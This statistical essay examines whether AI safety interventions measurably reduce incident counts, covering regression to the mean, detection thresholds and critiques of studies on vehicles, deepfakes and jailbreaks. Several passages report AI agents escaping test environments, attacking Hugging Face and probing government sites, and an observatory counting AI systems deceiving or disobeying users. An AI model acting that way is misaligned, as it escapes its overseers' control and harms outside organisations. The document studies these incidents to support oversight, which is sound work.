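The postponement makes 2 August 2026 hard to use as a placebo date for the high-risk duties, even though they did not start then as planned. The amendments took effect six days earlier, when some companies had presumably finished preparing for the duties, so early compliance could already have reduced incidents. The power to fine developers of general-purpose models also began on 2 August.

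### Interventions that follow bad months

Companies and governments often act because of a recent incident, so the timing of a measure depends on the count it is supposed to change. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention that Replit had to update its coding agent after a failure that users first reported on X drew a lot of attention. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model after a "loss of control" incident, according to Sentinel, a forecasting group. Every use of that power would therefore come just after an incident.

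Introducing a safeguard after an unusually bad month makes it look effective even if it does nothing, because high counts tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose a product averages 20 incidents a month with no trend, and by chance has 32 in month 12. The company responds with a safeguard that has no effect, and the count returns to 20 a month for the next year. The monthly average falls from 21 in the year before the safeguard to 20 in the year after, an apparent reduction of 5%.

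Allowing for a trend makes this error worse. A straight line fitted to the first year slopes upwards because the highest month comes last, and it forecasts an average of 26.5 incidents a month for the second year. Compared with that forecast, the safeguard appears to have prevented 25% of incidents, even though it had no effect.

Leaving out month 12 removes the error in this example. But if the 32 incidents were the start of a lasting rise, for instance after a new model began to operate users' computers, leaving them out would make the baseline too low. A safeguard that cut the count from 32 to 25 would then seem to have raised it from 20 to 25. To tell a chance peak from a lasting rise, the analyst needs evidence from outside the series, such as usage figures or the counts for similar products.

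### Disclosures and pauses in the summer of 2026

From July to September 2026, incidents, disclosures and pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic followed one another so closely that none of their dates suits a before-and-after comparison. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI publicly called it an "unprecedented" cyber incident on 22 July, according to Profile.ru's *"Потеря контроля" над ИИ* (2026).

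OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own models, and Anthropic then disclosed, all at once, three cases in which Claude had escaped a test environment. The breaches happened in evaluations dating back to April, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 6 August 2026) discusses three recent incidents at the two companies and raises the question of whether frontier developers have crossed a shared capability threshold. They may have, but incidents disclosed close together are weaker evidence of this than incidents that happened close together would be.

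The pauses came next:

- On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, which Profile.ru links to the Hugging Face attack.
- On 31 August Anthropic reported, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.
- In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

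OpenAI's August and September announcements were only about five weeks apart. During those weeks, the company also started a new process for staff to report safety problems, which could raise the number of recorded incidents while the pauses lowered it.

The pauses also affect different kinds of incident differently. Like the suspension of Zhuzhou's robotaxis, they reduced exposure, here by reducing the testing and training in which agents could break out. They did not change the models already in public use, so users' reports should not have fallen in the short run. If those reports did fall after 18 August, fading publicity or regression to the mean would be a more likely explanation than the pause.

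### The Loss of Control Observatory's July count

The best-known count from that summer comes from the Loss of Control Observatory. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The observatory collects posts on X in which users share evidence that an AI system disobeyed or deceived them. It recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), which summarises the observatory's report of 28 August.

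July's rise looks smaller against a longer record. Incidents rose from 5.3 a day in June to 9.9 in July, but the observatory had already recorded a peak of 10.5 a day in March. Over the 30 days to 7 August the rate was a record 11.3 a day, but that was only 8% above March. An analyst who compared March with June would have found that incidents had halved, and could have attributed the fall to any safeguard introduced in April or May.

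The difference between June and July is too large to be ordinary day-to-day noise, but its cause is uncertain. Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the think tank, who describe the observatory's method, found that the variance of its daily counts was 1.80 times what the Poisson model predicts. Even after correcting for this extra variance, the rise is almost five standard errors from zero.

For an incident to be counted here, a user has to notice the behaviour, recognise it as a problem and post about it, as Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) points out. Most users who do this are software developers. News about rogue agents could raise the count by making all three steps more likely.

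Repeated posts about one famous case should have little effect on the count, because the observatory merges duplicates. In its data up to March, 112 of the 895 qualifying posts were about one agent that had deleted a user's emails, and the observatory counted them as one incident. It also tries to exclude tests, so the attack on Hugging Face should not be part of July's total. If publicity raised the count, it did so mainly by prompting more people to post their own cases.

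The observatory's earlier data give a rough idea of how large that effect can be. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected about 3.4 million posts. A language model selected 183,420 as possible reports of scheming, which the researchers define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals its users or developers did not intend. A stronger model scored the strength of the evidence in each selected post from 0 to 9. The 895 posts that scored at least 5 described 698 separate incidents.

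Incidents grew much faster than the discussion around them. They rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month of data to 319 in the last, while the number of possible reports rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. In a regression by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, the trend coefficient for incidents was 0.013 a day, or about 47% growth a month. When they added the daily numbers of both kinds of post, the coefficient fell to 0.008, or about 27% a month, and remained statistically significant.

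If the volume of posts explained the same share of the July rise, the daily rate would still have increased by about 47% instead of 87%. This figure is only a guide, because the volume of posts is an imperfect measure of attention. As with searches for deepfakes, adjusting for it can remove some real growth. It can also leave in growth that is not real, since users may have learned to attach better screenshots, which would push more posts over the threshold of 5 without any change in the AI systems. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that more use of AI agents, changes in reporting and changes in the models could each explain the increase. They have no figure for the total number of interactions, so they cannot calculate a rate per interaction.

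Daily counts would show when the July increase began, which could rule out some explanations. If reports stayed at June's rate until Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, they would have had to rise to about 14 a day for the rest of the month to reach July's total of 306. If they instead ran at 9.9 a day from 1 July, the increase began two weeks before the disclosure, and publicity about the attack could not have started it. The total for the 30 days to 7 August fits either pattern, with about 11 reports a day in the first week of August under the first and about 16 under the second.

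Profile.ru reports that the share of serious cases has been growing, which is some evidence that attention does not explain the whole rise in incidents. If publicity had mainly led people to post trivial cases they used to ignore, that share should have fallen. More use of agents with access to files and accounts would raise the number and severity of incidents, even if the models behaved no worse in any given task.

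In late August, the OECD's incident monitor created a separate entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), for news of another source's July total. The monitor's own count therefore rose by one because the other source had published its figure.

### The smallest effect that two years of data can show

Suppose an intervention does have a clean start date, unrelated to recent incidents and with no other change nearby. The remaining condition is enough data. Assume a database records 30 incidents a month, about the average for the AI Incident Database in 2025, for 12 months before the intervention and 12 months after it. Assume also that the variance is 1.9 times the Poisson value, close to the observatory's 1.80, and that there is no autocorrelation. The smallest reduction that an analyst has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% significance level follows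 in four steps:

1. Each year has 12 × 30 = 360 incidents.
2. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error of the difference between the two years is √(1.9 × (1/360 + 1/360)) ≈ 0.103.
3. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, or 0.288.
4. Since e^(−0.288) ≈ 0.75, the smallest detectable reduction is about 25%.

Adding a trend term roughly doubles the standard error, because a step at the midpoint resembles a trend. This raises the required effect to 0.577 and the smallest detectable reduction to about 44%.

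These figures are slightly optimistic. A measure that works leaves fewer incidents in the second year, which makes the estimate less precise. Allowing for this raises the two thresholds to 27% and 49%. The table applies the fuller calculation to shorter and longer records, and adds the number of times the leading model would change at the pace of 2024 to 2026:

| Months on each side | Smallest detectable reduction, no trend term | Smallest detectable reduction, with a trend term | Changes of leading model over the whole record |
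|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 82% | 4 |
| 6 | 37% | 64% | 7 |
| 12 | 27% | 49% | 15 |
| 24 | 19% | 36% | 29 |

The median stay of a leading model is seven weeks. With only that much data on each side, the threshold is about 67% even without a trend term. Only very large effects can therefore be detected in a record short enough to avoid other releases, and detecting a moderate effect requires a longer record, which includes many other changes that could have caused it.

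Atherton's latest quarterly count shows the database growing faster, at about 49 new entries a month, which would lower the 12-month thresholds slightly, to 21% and 40%. Autocorrelation would raise the thresholds. If neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.3, the simple 25% figure rises to about 31%.

These thresholds apply to the total count, which a safeguard against one kind of harm may barely change. If 3 of the 30 monthly incidents involve chatbots and self-harm, a safeguard that prevented all 3 would reduce the total by 10%. It would reduce a separate count of those cases to zero, which an analyst could probably detect. A safeguard that prevented a third of those cases would be undetectable in either count.

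Pooling estimates for similar safeguards is a more promising way to gain precision. If four companies, each with 30 incidents a month, adopt the same kind of safeguard on different dates, averaging the four estimates halves the standard error. With a trend term and 12 months of data on each side of the start date, the smallest detectable reduction falls from 49% to about 27%. A new model from one company would coincide with only one of the four start dates, so it would distort the average much less. The gain depends on the companies' incidents being independent, so a news story that raises reporting for all four at once would reduce it.

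## Published attempts to measure the effect of AI interventions

Researchers have made few attempts to measure whether an AI intervention changed the number of incidents. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, the field has no agreed way to compare incident data over time. Four attempts examine what happened around dated events, and only one of them uses a comparison series:

| Intervention | Outcome | Treatment of the trend | Comparison series | Reported result |
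|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 events in the history of automated vehicles | AIID incidents a month | None | None | No significant change |
| 22 laws, platform rules and other measures on deepfakes | AIID incidents a month, adjusted | Curve fitted to the whole record | None | A fall after one event, a rise after another |
| A US vote on deepfakes and the closure of a deepfake website | Posts a week on three other websites | Mix of other subforums | Yes | Increases |
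| A ChatGPT update in June 2023 | Jailbreak prompts shared online | Earlier growth projected forward | None | A fall |

### Seventeen vehicle events

Abraham and colleagues chose 17 events: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three launches of new services. They measured the AIID's monthly vehicle incidents in standard deviations and used a t-test to compare the average for the six months before each event with the average for the six months after it. They then corrected the p-values for multiple testing, since 17 tests at the 5% level would produce almost one false positive on average. None of the changes was significant after the correction.

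| Event | Date | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot | May 2016 | +0.84 |
| First federal policy on automated vehicles | September 2016 | −1.17 |
| Second federal policy | September 2017 | +1.97 |
| Fatal crash of an Uber test vehicle | March 2018 | −0.68 |
| Uber suspends testing | March 2018 | −0.68 |
| Waymo starts driverless service in San Francisco | March 2022 | +0.37 |
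| Cruise suspends operations | October 2023 | +0.37 |

The comparison does not adjust for a trend, but this matters little here. At the growth rate Abraham and colleagues estimated for these incidents, counts in consecutive half-years would differ by only about 6%.

The shortage of incidents is a much bigger problem. The AIID averaged 0.62 vehicle incidents a month, or about four in six months. If a measure had ended vehicle incidents altogether, an analyst would typically have seen four in the six months before it and none in the six months after. An exact test gives that result a p-value of 0.125, so even a completely effective measure would not have shown a statistically significant effect.

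Abraham and colleagues nevertheless consider the lack of significant results informative. They suggest that companies respond to a serious crash so quickly that the six months afterwards include both the shock and the recovery. Uber, for example, stopped testing within nine days of its fatal crash. Their explanation may be right, but data this sparse would look much the same if companies had responded slowly or not at all.

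The direction of the changes is no more informative. Of the eight events they expected to reduce risk, three were followed by a fall, four by a rise and one by little change. Of the nine they expected to increase it, three were followed by a rise, four by a fall and two by little change. They were right about six events and wrong about eight, about what chance would produce.

The 17 estimates are not independent either. Uber's crash and its suspension of testing happened in the same month, so they have the same before and after periods and the same estimate. Other events share most of their data. For example, the second federal policy came six months before Uber's crash, so the months after the policy are nearly the same as the months before the crash. Incidents were unusually frequent in that half-year, which makes the policy look harmful and Uber's suspension look helpful.

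### The Cruise suspension in two records

In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet, and the company suspended its service. The AIID's count of vehicle incidents then rose by 0.37 standard deviations. But in California's mandatory records, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. When Abraham and colleagues ran a changepoint algorithm on Cruise's reports alone, it found a break within three months of the suspension.

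After Cruise's cars were taken off the road, the monthly incident count in the AIID rose by 0.37 standard deviations. The standard deviation is about 0.87 incidents, so this is only about two extra incidents over six months. An analyst with only the AIID would have concluded that taking the cars off the road did nothing or made matters worse.

Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a surge in media coverage. Extra articles about the Cruise crash would not raise the incident count, but they could have prompted people to submit other incidents they would otherwise have ignored.

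Another difference is that the AIID figure includes every company's vehicles, while the California figure covers only Cruise's, so incidents at other companies could have increased as Cruise's stopped. A fairer test would compare Cruise's entries in the AIID with its mandatory reports. It would also need consistent dates, because Abraham and colleagues place the dragging incident in October 2023 in their main discussion but in January 2023 in their analysis of severity.

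The fall in the mandatory reports is convincing because it was large, sudden and limited to a known company. It confirms that an intervention can be detected from mandatory reports. Like Zhuzhou's suspension, though, it gives no evidence about safety per mile.

An analyst could use difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of an intervention that leaves the cars on the road, such as a software update at Cruise alone. Waymo's collisions per mile would be the comparison series. Cruise and Waymo both reported their collisions and mileage in California, so the necessary data exist.

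### The deepfake model

For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues removed an estimated trend before comparing the periods around each event. They used 296 AIID incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and fitted this negative binomial regression:

log(expected incidents) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × searches + log(exposure)

Here t is time, measured from the middle of the record. "Searches" is Google search interest in the word "deepfake", and the exposure term is the paper's proxy based on GitHub stars.

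The estimate for t² was positive, which suggests accelerating growth, but it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The estimate for t was small and far from significant (p = 0.526). Neither result rules out growth, because the exposure proxy already accounts for some of it.

They then calculated the "excess risk" for each month:

excess risk = log(recorded incidents) − log(expected incidents)

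A month with twice as many incidents as the model predicts has an excess of log 2, or about 0.69, and a month with half as many has an excess of −0.69. Abraham and colleagues express the results in standard deviations of this series.

The model has no term for any of the interventions. A lasting reduction in incidents would therefore bend the fitted curve downwards, and subtracting the curve would remove part of the effect, as in the earlier example of one-sided detrending. This loss is small for comparisons between neighbouring three-month periods. It would be about 6% with a straight-line trend and an event in the middle of the 103 months.

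The trend that the curve fails to remove is a more serious problem. In a detailed division of the record, the excess risk fell by about 0.57 standard deviations a month from February to September 2025. Its average would therefore be about 2.3 standard deviations lower in the three months after May 2025 than in the three months before, even if nothing relevant happened in May. This drop is larger than any effect that Abraham and colleagues report for a real intervention.

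Abraham and colleagues also made a modelling choice that favoured larger movements in the series. The data fitted best with a negative binomial parameter for extra variation of 0.5, but they used 1.5 because lower values left the series too smooth for their changepoint algorithm. They confirmed that the long-term rise in deepfake risk appears with several values of the parameter. The estimates for individual events need the same check because they depend on much smaller movements.

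### TikTok's policy and Facebook's challenge

Abraham and colleagues compared the average excess risk in the three months before and after each of 22 events. Their selected results are:

| Event | Date | Before | After | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas law on election deepfakes | September 2019 | −0.54 | −1.08 | −0.54 | 0.305 |
| Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge | December 2019 | −1.42 | +0.35 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
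| California's deepfake laws | January 2020 | −1.08 | +0.01 | +1.09 | 0.146 |
| TikTok's policy update | August 2020 | +0.05 | −1.73 | −1.78 | 0.002 |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | −0.41 | +0.03 | +0.44 | 0.288 |
| EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | −0.43 | −0.14 | +0.29 | 0.068 |

Taken literally, the estimates mean that TikTok's new rules greatly reduced deepfake risk and that Facebook's competition to build better detection software greatly increased it. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the competition may have led people to discover more deepfakes. They describe all the estimates as associations in time, and warn that the short windows may overlap with other events or longer trends. But they also write, less cautiously, that TikTok's early intervention "did work".

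The 2020 data contain too few incidents to support either conclusion. The AIID recorded 0.2 deepfake incidents a month up to June 2020 and 0.3 a month from July 2020 to September 2021, so each three-month average is based on about one incident. The recorded rate was also slightly higher in the later period, which includes TikTok's policy, so the fall in excess risk does not reflect a lasting fall in incidents.

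Months without incidents are another problem, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and analysts have to substitute another value. If they use 0.5, for example, the excess risk in an empty month is log(0.5) minus the log of the expected count. During a run of empty months, the excess risk then changes only when the expected count changes. More searches for "deepfake" would raise the expected count and make the risk appear to fall, even though recorded incidents stayed at zero.

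The very low p-value for TikTok is also a warning sign. With three months on each side, a t-test gives a p-value of 0.002 only if the difference is about 7.2 standard errors. The monthly values within each window must therefore have had a standard deviation of no more than about 0.3, compared with 1 for the whole series. Sparse counts can easily be this uniform. If there was one incident in each of the three months before the policy and none in the three months after, a t-test could show a highly significant fall, but an exact test of three incidents against none gives a p-value of 0.25.

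The timing is not clear evidence for an effect of TikTok's policy either. In the detailed division of the record, the changepoint algorithm dates the start of the low period to July 2020, the month before the policy. Abraham and colleagues label that period "COVID-era suppression", which suggests the pandemic as another explanation for the fall.

Many of the comparisons also use the same months. The averages after the Texas law and before California's laws are both −1.08, apparently because both cover October to December 2019. The three months after Facebook's challenge began also followed California's laws and Facebook's own ban on deepfakes, which both date from the first week of January 2020. If these measures affected the count, the estimate of +1.77 for the challenge includes their effects too.

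Such overlaps are also common later in the record. The 22 events fall in only 19 months, and 13 of the events come between January 2023 and May 2024. A US executive order and the G7's code of conduct for AI developers both date from 30 October 2023, and the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety by governments at a British summit, followed two days later. A monthly series cannot be used to estimate a separate effect for each of them.

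Abraham and colleagues conclude that rules on individual platforms can reduce deepfake risk but that laws and international agreements cannot reach the anonymous people who make deepfakes. This difference is plausible, because a platform can remove a video without knowing who made it, but the evidence for it is weak. Seven of the 22 events are platform policies, and TikTok's in 2020 is the only one they single out as a success. The EU AI Act's entry into force is also a poor test of legislation, because the Act imposed no duties on companies at that date.

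About one incident per window is too few to estimate the effect of TikTok's policy with any statistical method. An analyst would need a more frequent outcome, such as the weekly number of deepfake videos in a random sample of TikTok posts. The analyst could then compare this with a similar sample from a video platform without the policy, provided that users did not move their videos there.

### Four waves of deepfake policy

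Abraham and colleagues also grouped the interventions into four waves and widened the comparison to six months on each side:

| Wave | Date | Change in excess risk | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early laws and platform bans | January 2020 | +1.00 | 0.007 |
| Technical standards and the proposed EU AI Act | January 2022 | +1.12 | 0.007 |
| International agreements on AI | October 2023 | +0.26 | 0.377 |
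| Labels for AI content on platforms | March 2024 | −0.16 | 0.378 |

Grouping the interventions avoids giving separate credit to measures that began within days of each other, but it also assigns a single date to measures that began far apart. For example, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nine months before the date assigned to the second wave.

The two significant results are increases. Abraham and colleagues say both fit an upward trend that was already under way, and they do not conclude that the policies caused harm. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the fitted curve had not removed the trend. Their detailed division of the record puts the second rise at October 2021, when the average excess risk went from −1.01 to −0.05. That rise came three months before the wave and was nearly as large as the effect attributed to the wave.

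The first wave also helps to explain the result for TikTok. The early laws and bans look harmful because excess risk was relatively high in the months that followed. Some of those months, from May to July 2020, are also the baseline for TikTok's policy, which looks effective because excess risk then fell again. It averaged −1.73 in autumn 2020, close to the −1.42 of the previous autumn.

### A deepfake bill and the closure of a website

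*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a study of online forums, has a stronger design because it uses frequent data and a comparison series. It examines the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a US federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025. Within a week, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, announced that it was closing after losing a critical service provider.

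The researchers recorded weekly activity on three other websites from November 2024 to September 2025, with about 25 weeks before the vote and 22 after it. Depending on the site, they counted new posts, new contributors and requests for deepfakes. They used other sexual content on the same site to build a synthetic control. If the whole site gained users or suffered an outage, the change would appear in the comparison series too.

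The counts come directly from the websites, so they do not depend on journalists or the editors of an incident database. They measure the spread of harmful material instead of recorded incidents, which gives the researchers far more events. One site's deepfake section alone had 104,418 posts.

Activity on all three sites stayed at or above the synthetic control, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report significant and lasting increases on each. They conclude that the bill and the closure together moved activity between websites instead of suppressing it.

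This is good evidence that people did not stop sharing deepfakes on the remaining sites. It is weaker evidence about total sharing, because the outcome measure leaves out the activity that disappeared with MrDeepfakes. Suppose MrDeepfakes had 1,000 posts a week and its closure led to 600 extra weekly posts elsewhere. Each of the other sites could show an increase while the total fell by 400 posts a week. To measure suppression, the analysis would have to compare total activity before and after the closure, counting MrDeepfakes' posts in the "before" total.

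The vote and the closure also came too close together to separate their effects. New arrivals from MrDeepfakes could have hidden a reduction caused by the bill. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro state that they estimate a compound effect. Researchers could estimate the bill's effect more cleanly if they found a website that the bill covered but that shared few users with MrDeepfakes.

On one of the sites, the numbers of posts and contributors began to rise before the vote. Users may have anticipated the law, or deepfakes may already have been growing faster than the comparison material. Britain also began enforcing new duties for websites in March 2025. These covered the comparison sections too, so their effect should partly cancel out, but only if they affected both kinds of material equally.

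The bill may also have affected the comparison sections, because it covers authentic images as well as deepfakes, and some sexual forums share leaked photographs. If users became more cautious about posting those, activity in the synthetic control would fall and deepfake activity would look too high by comparison. Excluding every section likely to contain leaked images would test for this.

The study also covers only the period before the law was effectively enforced, since the researchers found no sign that the sites were removing deepfakes. Repeating the analysis around the first prosecutions or large-scale removals would test whether enforcement changes the outcome.

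### ChatGPT's June 2023 update

Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, examined a safeguard built into a model, OpenAI's June 2023 update to ChatGPT. They used more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts, which are messages written to get around a chatbot's restrictions, from December 2022 to December 2023. They projected the pre-update growth in prompts forward and compared it with the decline recorded after the update. They present the gap as an illustration of how regulation, by companies or governments, can reduce misuse.

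The baseline for this projection has only seven monthly counts, including June. Even if the underlying trend were a straight line, a forecast for December 2023 would have a 95% margin of about ±5.2 times the standard deviation of the monthly noise, or ±52 prompts if that standard deviation were 10. The true margin is wider because nobody knows whether early growth would have continued in a straight line, accelerated or levelled off.

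Interest in jailbreaks could have faded as the first excitement about ChatGPT passed, or users could have moved to private groups that the collection did not cover. Counts of jailbreak prompts for a chatbot that did not change in June 2023 would help to separate these explanations from the effect of the update, but there is no such comparison series.

The number of prompts is also an ambiguous measure of safety. If an update blocks the known prompts, users may give up and share fewer, or they may write many new ones to replace them. An effective safeguard could therefore cause the count to rise. The share of attempts that succeed would measure safety more directly.

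Data from real conversations give the claim some support. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's models and, with users' consent, collected about a million conversations. In April and May 2023, a larger share of the chatbot's replies than of users' messages was toxic. After June, toxic replies declined sharply, and their share fell below that of toxic user messages. The researchers attribute this mainly to OpenAI's update of 27 June.

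The comparison with users' messages is useful because the toxic share of replies would also fall if users made fewer toxic requests. Replies became less toxic relative to the messages, which suggests a change in the chatbot's behaviour. But data collection began on 9 April, less than three months before the update.

At almost the same time, Zhao and colleagues suspended their GPT-4 service to save money, leaving only their GPT-3.5 service running from July to October 2023. Suppose GPT-4 had produced 30% of replies and 15% of those were toxic, compared with 8% for GPT-3.5. Removing GPT-4 would lower the overall toxic share from about 10% to 8% without making either model safer.

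The data record the model version behind each conversation, so an analyst could avoid this problem by leaving out GPT-4 and comparing the March and June versions of GPT-3.5. A better test would be an experiment in which OpenAI sent the same old requests to both versions. This would hold users, season and publicity constant and isolate the effect of the update on replies.

Cebrian and colleagues also project the OECD monitor's monthly total to 2030. Their worst case exceeds 2,500 incidents and hazards a month, the middle case reaches about 1,000, and the best case falls below the level of 2024. They associate the middle and best cases with regulation. The projections use exponential smoothing, which extends past counts and gives more weight to recent months. This method cannot estimate the effect of regulation, so the link is an assumption.

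A change in the OECD's classification method could make future data appear to confirm the best case. Cebrian and colleagues used data up to October 2024, which peaked at 844 a month in early 2024. The OECD changed its method in November 2024, and the monitor's later peak was 435 a month. An analyst who combined the old and new figures would see a large decline, at least part of which could come from the change of method.

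### Internal monitoring and compliance

Another approach is to compare incidents with and without a safety practice, instead of changes over time. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) classifies 480 AIID incidents by who detected them. Companies' internal monitoring found 24 and outsiders found the other 456. The paper rates 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with Article 72 of the EU AI Act, compared with 5.3% of the others.

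This avoids the problem of shared time trends but makes the comparison circular. Article 72 requires companies to monitor their systems after release, so an incident that a company found through its own monitoring is likely to look compliant almost by definition. Under a broader American framework for managing AI risk, the gap is much smaller, at 95.8% against 58.1%.

The sample of internally detected incidents is also unusual. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* acknowledges that companies often find and fix problems without disclosing them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of production incidents, which implies that automated monitors found most of the rest. In the AIID, internal monitoring accounts for only 5%. The figures are not directly comparable because the cloud incidents need not have harmed anyone, but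 the difference suggests that very few internally detected problems reach the database.

Even a perfect comparison of compliance would not measure the effect on incident counts. Researchers could measure that effect if similar companies introduced internal monitoring on different dates. They would need to count harms using an independent source, such as hospital records or customer complaints, because better monitoring would lead the companies themselves to find more incidents.

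### Forecasts without policy effects

Forecasters who projected the AIID's annual totals in January 2026 declined to estimate the effects of policies. They thought credible causal estimates would be difficult using the database alone, because its incident counts reflect changes in detection and reporting as well as real harm. They believed stronger designs would probably need outside data and more years of data after each intervention. They proposed using the current data for scenarios with explicit policy assumptions, which they considered more realistic.

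Their own forecast extends percentage growth from past totals, with a change in the growth rate around 2021 and extra weight on recent years. It predicts that annual incidents will be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030. When they tested the method on 2022 to 2024, it did much better than a simple average of recent years in 2024, when incidents surged, but it did not beat that average every time.

Although the forecast leaves out future policies, its range is too wide for it to serve as the counterfactual for a new law. If incidents would have grown 11-fold without the law, and the law prevented 45% of them, the total would still grow about 6-fold and remain within the forecast. A law adopted in 2026 would also have only four full years of data after its adoption by the end of 2030.
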